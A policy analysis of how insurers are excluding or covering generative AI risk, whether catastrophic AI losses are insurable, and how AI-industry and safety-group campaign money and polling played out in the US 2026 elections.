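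In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three ISO exclusions and a broader one from the insurer Berkley:

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What the policy stops covering |
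|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors, fiduciary | Claims from using or developing AI, including a failure to spot AI content from others |

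If a restaurant's chatbot told a customer with a nut allergy that a dish was safe, the first exclusion could leave the restaurant to pay for the customer's injury.

Insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, the national association of independent insurance agents, reports on more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January and late April. Exclusions of all kinds outnumbered extensions of coverage by about two to one. Seven insurers, including Liberty Mutual and AXA, accounted for over 60 percent of the filings on generative AI. Regulators had approved more than 41 percent and rejected less than 1 percent, so most of the rest were presumably still pending. Reasons for rejection included vague definitions, excessive breadth and conflicts with new state AI laws.

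An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted it. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risk, because a policy that excludes something most customers do every day is hard to sell. Brokers, who earn their living by arranging cover, have objected to exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*) reported that brokers already faced a divided market with no clear standard.

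Some insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, but Fenwick finds exclusions more common. Trout and colleagues call the new cover early and inconsistent, though they think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. The analysts whose work the Big “I” summarises expect some exclusions to make exceptions for AI use that a business discloses and can have audited. That would give ordinary businesses a financial reason to want AI that outsiders can check.

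### Requests for incident data

Insurers need to know what goes wrong and what it costs. Trout and colleagues ask governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, much as public companies must disclose serious cyberattacks. They also want a database of voluntary, anonymous reports like the one NASA runs for aviation, an accreditation system for outside auditors, and a research institute modelled on the one that car insurers founded. The proposals on incidents and auditors resemble what existing AI safety laws require or what the FRONTIER Act would add.

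The contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them did not necessarily endorse every claim, and none made commitments on behalf of an employer. Their work shows that some people in insurance see a use for incident reports, but not that a company like QBE would lobby in Sacramento to defend those reports.

Cyber insurers also kept their claims data to themselves for years, hoping for an advantage in pricing, and the major ones did not form a joint data company until 2021. By then they had struggled to agree on standard policy wording or minimum security requirements for customers. Insurers use algorithms too, so they may resist AI rules that apply to them. Colorado's first AI act let them comply through existing insurance rules.

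Efforts to improve disclosure could weaken liability. In October President Trump's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. A month later its officials proposed encouraging disclosure by easing liability instead, as Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. Insurers would gain from more information about failures, but businesses that face fewer lawsuits buy less liability insurance.

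### Why insurers may leave catastrophes to others

Insurers are unlikely to cover losses as large as the billion-dollar disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy's limit. The market would probably fail for policies much above $500 million. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical rates for cyber insurance. The largest developers could also insure themselves through subsidiaries.

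*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including random losses, a probability and severity that insurers can assess, and a limit on the largest loss. Insurers have almost no record of catastrophic AI failures from which to assess their probability. Even a good record would soon be outdated, since Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

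Losses from AI may also arrive together, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million claim, and holds $200 million to pay them. On average it will owe $100 million a year. Whether it survives depends on how the failures are linked:

| Cause of the claims | Average yearly cost | Chance that claims exceed $200 million | Likely bill in such a year |
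|---|---|---|---|
| Each business fails independently | $100 million | Less than 1 in 500 | Slightly over $200 million |
| Three AI providers equally share 80 percent of the businesses, and a fault hits all of a provider's customers | $100 million | About 3 in 100 | About $2.7 billion |
| One provider serves every business, and a fault hits them all | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |

Real faults would rarely hit every customer, so the last two rows exaggerate the problem. Still, claims that an insurer could routinely cover when spread out can ruin it when many customers claim at once, even if the average cost is the same. Insurers can protect themselves by excluding failures of the underlying model from coverage, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, but they then have little reason to lobby for safer models.

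Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well. Early nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000. But the government had to push insurers to cover nuclear plants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government stepped in. If insurers expect a similar rescue after an AI disaster, they have less reason to spend money preventing one.

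### Businesses that use other companies' AI

A hospital, local bank or shop that uses an AI agent can lose money when the model behind it fails. Commercial software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes, often at about a year's fees. Suppose a credit union pays $100,000 a year for an agent that sends $5 million to the wrong accounts. Under such a cap, it could recover up to $100,000 from the supplier. If its insurance excluded AI failures, it would have to absorb the other $4.9 million or try to get the money back from the recipients.

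Exclusions might therefore do more than arguments about catastrophe to interest local businesses in developer liability. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, suggests that businesses might also respond by using less AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors. Lost sales could give developers their own reason to accept more liability or outside audits.

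The recent federal proposals on liability came from politicians:

- The AI LEAD Act, from the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would let individuals and attorneys general sue over harmful AI products. It would also make some contract clauses that protect developers unenforceable, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

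Hospitals have not consistently supported AI rules. In California, hospital companies lobbied against the nurses' bill AB 2575, which would have taken a legal defence away from hospitals as well as developers. Colorado's hospital association backed the state's 2026 AI act, which divides fault between developers and deployers. But the act also exempted health care providers from most duties, so the association's support may have had little to do with liability.

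A business that uses AI also has reason to be careful about asking for stricter liability, since courts may apply it to that business as well as to the AI's developer. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies deploying their models may deserve a share. Large banks can negotiate better contracts instead of asking for stricter liability, but community banks and small hospitals usually can't, so they have more to gain from a statute.

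The Trump administration has taken both sides on developer liability. Its March 2026 framework recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). By October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured holding developers financially responsible under existing law, which he thought would work better than new rules. But legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and there are few precedents for who pays when an agent goes wrong (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Businesses that want to recover their losses may therefore need a new statute.

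### Requiring developers to insure

Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and barring them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Since the ordinary market would probably not sell this insurance, developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could force insurers to provide the insurance jointly.

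Either arrangement would create an organisation that stood to lose billions in a catastrophe, a risk no insurer currently takes by choice. But a mutual would belong to the AI developers, so it would be unlikely to support rules they opposed. A joint body of insurers would be more independent, though Trout expects it to charge more and spend less on prevention. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, but the company did not fund the research.

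Critics worry that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout replies partly by citing a study of changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that the insurance lobby had surprisingly little influence. That finding eases the worry, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from insurers as allies.

### Insurers as a constituency

Insurers have the reach and organisation that AI safety groups lack. Their local agents sell policies in every part of the country, and they deal with regulators in every state. Their trade associations already exist for other reasons, and the airbag dispute shows they can pursue one safety rule for decades.

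Insurers have a much weaker stake in AI safety rules. An insurer that covers AI failures will want fewer of them, but one that excludes AI can ignore the subject. Insurance agents have an even narrower concern, which is that a client might sue them for failing to mention a new exclusion. The Big “I”, a trade association for independent agents, tells them to read renewals closely for this reason. Agents therefore have a reason to want clear wording and coverage they can sell, but not necessarily to defend audits of frontier developers.

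Insurers' interests align most closely with AI safety rules on incident reports and outside audits, which could help insurers set prices. Some people in the industry have written about this interest, but it has not yet become a campaign. States could strengthen it by giving insurers anonymised versions of the incident reports that developers file, since insurers that relied on the data would lose it if a legislature repealed the law. Current laws cover only the most serious incidents, which are too rare to help insurers price ordinary policies, so states would also have to collect reports of smaller failures.

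## Votes and campaign money in the 2026 elections

AI developers, their investors and their employees spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, both to win and to prevent AI safety rules. Much of the money went through super PACs, campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Public First, a network that favours stricter rules, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The election weakened the opponents of AI rules in Congress, but it is poor evidence that voters or campaign donors punished them for their views on AI.

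### Three campaign networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. Public First launched some months later to counter it and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attack candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together. The table draws mainly on Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide that tracks what each side's money bought:

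| Network | Main donors | Federal spending by 6 November | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | $27.9 million for the industry side as a whole | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
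| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to the network's nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | $44.4 million, including the two groups below | Four named Democrats won; four named Republicans lost and one won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, unions of teachers and professors, Democratic donors | Included above | Every candidate they targeted lost |

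Supporters of stricter rules outspent the industry side in federal races. That is unusual for a cause whose benefits are spread across many people, and it was possible largely because of funding from one AI developer and its staff.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money range from $72 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
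|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs for or against federal candidates, from Transformer's tracker |
| $79 million | AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, from the writer Molly White's tracker |
| More than $180 million | Donations to AI super PACs and nonprofits by late September |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups combined |

The second figure comes from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The last two figures are easy to misread. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) totals donations, which a group can save, use for lobbying or spend on advertisements that support no candidate. About $170 million of White's $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, and the remaining $80 million almost exactly matches the total for AI alone in her tracker.

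The Leading the Future network started with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so it apparently used about $80 million. But the entire industry side's tracked federal spending was only $27.9 million. State elections probably explain part of the difference, because federal records omit them. Chenoweth (2026) reported in August, in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that super PACs on both sides were active in those races. Staff and general advertising also cost money, and the original $100 million may have included unpaid pledges.

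Sources can give different spending totals even for a single race. Transformer's tracker lists $3.2 million in spending by Leading the Future on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, while White's lists nearly $4.1 million and press reports give $4.8 million. Final federal reports were due on 3 December, so all these totals could rise.

### Safe seats and competitive races

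A super PAC can build an impressive record by spending small sums on candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this by separating safe races from competitive ones. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, said its candidates won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White found that they won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to supporting candidates who lost.

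Leading the Future followed a similar strategy in the autumn, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

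White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, also found that the side AI and cryptocurrency groups supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the morning after the election. But cryptocurrency groups had spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, so the combined figures are weak evidence about AI. By White's count, the AI industry itself spent only about $6.2 million on losing Republican Senate candidates in South Carolina, Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and two thirds of that went to Graham.

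Leading the Future entered so few competitive races that its win rate depends on how people classify them. Gage counts three and says the network lost them all. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Gage also credits the network with one win outside its safe seats, by the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, which is hard to reconcile with losing every competitive race. According to White's records, the network's $509,000 in North Carolina went to the Republican Laurie Buckhout's primary campaign. Buckhout won the nomination but lost in November, so the race could reasonably be counted as a win or a loss.

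### A record that proves little

Gage's guide scores Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together "11 for 11", which appears to be the best record of any group. That score counts Jon Husted, the Republican who lost the Ohio Senate race, twice because both groups targeted him, so they defeated ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in an election in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

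Suppose a group attacks ten candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of losing anyway. If the results were independent, there would be about a 35 percent chance that all ten would lose even if the group's advertisements changed no votes. The chance is higher in a landslide because candidates of the same party tend to lose together. Gage also cautions that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave.

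The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, is slightly better evidence, because a Democratic landslide can't explain it. But it is one race, and an incumbent might lose for many other reasons. A fairer test, which none of these tallies provides, would compare the groups' targets with equally vulnerable politicians whom nobody attacked over AI.

The landslide also affected the other networks. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour Republicans. If Public First's Republicans lost for the same reason as Leading the Future's, their defeats are weak evidence about support for AI safety rules.

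The advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement in the analysis called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A vote won by either advertisement would not show the voter's opinion on AI.

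### The New York primary

The most expensive contest over AI was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional district. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two fifths of their total spending on primaries.

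Bores came second, as Leading the Future wanted, even though it spent less than the network supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally in Congress. It may have hoped to frighten other legislators. A state senator considering an audit bill now knows that the industry might spend millions against the bill's author, and that another network might spend more to defend them.

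In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The primary gives that view some support, but the money could still matter if it leads legislators to decide that a bill isn't worth the trouble. Campaign results cannot measure that influence, and if a bill is never introduced, there is no legislative vote to examine either.

### What voters told pollsters

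Most Americans distrust AI and want the government to act on it. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters early in 2026, 57 percent said AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). By October, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults in the same survey wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same proportion wanted it to protect workers.

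Voters also support specific rules. A Republican polling firm, Inquire, surveyed about 500 likely voters in each of Iowa and Ohio two weeks before the election. Stanciuc reports that all ten AI proposals it tested won at least 73 percent support in both states. Government testing of models before release won 85 percent in Iowa and 87 percent in Ohio. The firm did not disclose in its memo who paid for the poll.

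It is less clear how many people voted on the issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet when a New York Times/Siena poll let people name their most important issue in their own words, less than 0.5 percent named either one, while 22 percent named the economy, the top answer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent chose AI as the country's most important problem. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports both of these results.

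These figures are compatible because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. The exit poll also mentioned AI to people who might not have thought of it themselves. It combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about electricity bills would count towards the 56 percent. Nor does that figure measure whether AI changed anyone's choice, since a lifelong Democrat could truthfully call AI a major factor and still have voted for the same candidate without it.

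In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) takes the exit poll as evidence that candidates who promised AI rules won. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim, however, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The polls on voters' most important issue support Hashim's view, although AI could have contributed indirectly through worries about jobs, corruption and the cost of electricity.

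### Agreeing with a policy and voting on it

More than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio told Inquire that they would be more likely to support a Senate candidate who favoured AI safety measures. Such answers are a poor forecast of votes, because candidates on a real ballot never differ on AI alone. Voters can easily tell a pollster that AI models should be tested, but to make a legislator vote for testing, they would have to know where the candidates stand, see a difference between them and care more about that difference than about the economy.

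A party's reputation on AI may also have mattered little in those two states. Democrats won both Senate races, although Inquire found that voters trusted the two parties equally on AI in Iowa and favored Republicans on the issue by four points in Ohio.

A small number of committed voters can still decide a very close election. In a House race with 300,000 votes, if half a percent of voters (1,500 people) switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 3,000 votes. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues cite guns and abortion as issues that have rarely been most voters' priority but have enough supporters to swing elections. But organising those supporters took decades, and many voters who put AI first probably already support the candidate they would otherwise switch to.

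Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Montana, one campaign advertisement showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. More often, though, Democrats criticised tax breaks for data centers, which does not commit them to any position on frontier models.

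### Whether AI safety becomes a Democratic cause

Public First tried to build support in both parties, but the election left it with few new Republican allies. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his Senate seat after Public First's network spent $263,000 on his primary. The four other Republicans Gage names all lost. The network also backed winning Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado.

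AI safety rules identified with one party risk becoming a target when the other returns to power. Patashnik and Zelizer observed that Congress is more likely to amend laws that passed over heavy opposition. Republicans who see only Democrats campaigning for AI rules may also come to see opposing the rules as a matter of party loyalty.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together may add to this danger. Gage describes their aim as making Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. That could win votes in 2028, and it may be the quickest way to get a strict law through a Democratic Congress, but the law's survival would then depend on Democratic victories. Public First's approach of supporting both parties would protect the rules better if it worked, but the Republicans it supports have to win their elections first.

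Voters have not yet sorted themselves this way. Republicans in the Iowa and Ohio polls liked AI more than Democrats did, but still preferred safety measures to fewer regulations, by 50 to 39 percent in Iowa and 56 to 38 percent in Ohio. In the October national survey, people in both parties worried about AI's effect on jobs, and respondents had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Republican politicians also ran on the issue. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised a lawsuit against OpenAI.

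For now, the division is mainly among politicians and donors. It could spread to voters if party leaders take opposite positions on AI safety over the next two years, because people who know little about a technical law often follow politicians they trust.

### Relying on money from an AI developer

Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on condition that the money not be used in elections. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to the network, and other employees donated to its super PACs. The restriction on Anthropic's gift makes less practical difference than it appears to, because money for general advocacy can free other donors' money for campaigns.

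Anthropic has said that AI companies have a responsibility to help ensure that AI serves the public, and that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It is large enough that California's and New York's safety laws apply to it, so it is paying to promote rules it would have to follow. Supporters can also argue that somebody had to counter Leading the Future, since parents' groups and nurses could not have raised $15 million for one primary.

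Campaign Legal Center opposes this spending and places Anthropic alongside OpenAI and the industry's investors in a small group of donors trying to elect people who will "advance their preferred policies". On this view, it matters little that one developer prefers stricter rules than another, because both are trying to shape the laws that will govern them, using money that ordinary citizens do not have.

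Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI safety rules, even if its concern about safety is sincere. A company that already tests its models and publishes safety plans loses little from a law that makes competitors do the same. Leading the Future argues that regulation entrenches established companies, and Anthropic is now one of them. In October it filed to sell shares to the public, reporting $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised it for warning of catastrophe while planning a share sale that would speed up AI development.

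By Olson's reasoning, such a donor has no financial reason to pay for rules that don't benefit it. Anthropic might fund support for incident reports and then oppose a licensing system or a long delay to its own models. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's own AI bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and a network that depends on the company would find it hard to campaign for the stronger bill.

Public First has some allies with other sources of money. Chris Larsen, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, funds a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the Colorado primary. Guardrails Alliance gets money from unions. Dream NYC relies on money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, so it is only partly independent of the industry.

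Opponents of AI rules will use the source of the campaign money to argue against those rules, since they can describe a safety bill as one company's attempt to hold back its rivals. The accusation would be less convincing if groups that do not profit from AI paid for more of the campaign and could refuse a compromise that suited Anthropic.

Both large networks say they will continue. Leading the Future has called its work a "multi-cycle effort" and is looking to 2028. But neither network answers to members, and either campaign could end if a handful of donors lost interest.

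### What the new Congress could pass

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, perhaps one that requires government approval for the most powerful models. Early projections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those seats, they could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes but would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

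Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, is updating the bill. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI developers, require reports of near misses as well as serious incidents, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. Trahan now describes the original bill's requirements, which once seemed the most supporters could hope for, as the minimum for a serious debate.

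President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Two thirds of each house would then have to vote to override, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives on the early projections:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
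| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11, or a quarter of them |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29, or one in six |

An override is therefore unlikely unless Republicans break with Trump in large numbers. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because AI companies are softening their opposition and the defeat discredited some of his advisers. That is possible, but it would depart sharply from Trump's record on AI. He could also demand broader pre-emption in return for signing. Democrats could attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants, though he could still veto the whole bill.

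Democrats may not agree among themselves either. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that the party won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus on AI. They add that voters will expect policies that affect their daily lives, which could draw effort towards jobs and electricity bills. A rule on reporting near misses would have no visible benefit for families before the next election.

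The new majority can use some of its powers without the president's signature. Committees can hold hearings and demand documents, and Representative Greg Casar has said Democrats will call the heads of AI companies to testify. Democratic leaders can also refuse to bring up any bill that overrides state AI laws. The three state safety laws should therefore be safe from federal override until January 2029, unless Democrats accept pre-emption in exchange for federal rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the varied state laws to continue even if Congress creates a national standard.

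The need for Republican votes could help a federal law last, because a bill that four Republican senators supported and Trump signed would be harder to dismiss as a Democratic project. Opponents would usually need 60 Senate votes to repeal it, but they could still cut the enforcing agency's budget or appoint officials who enforce the law weakly.
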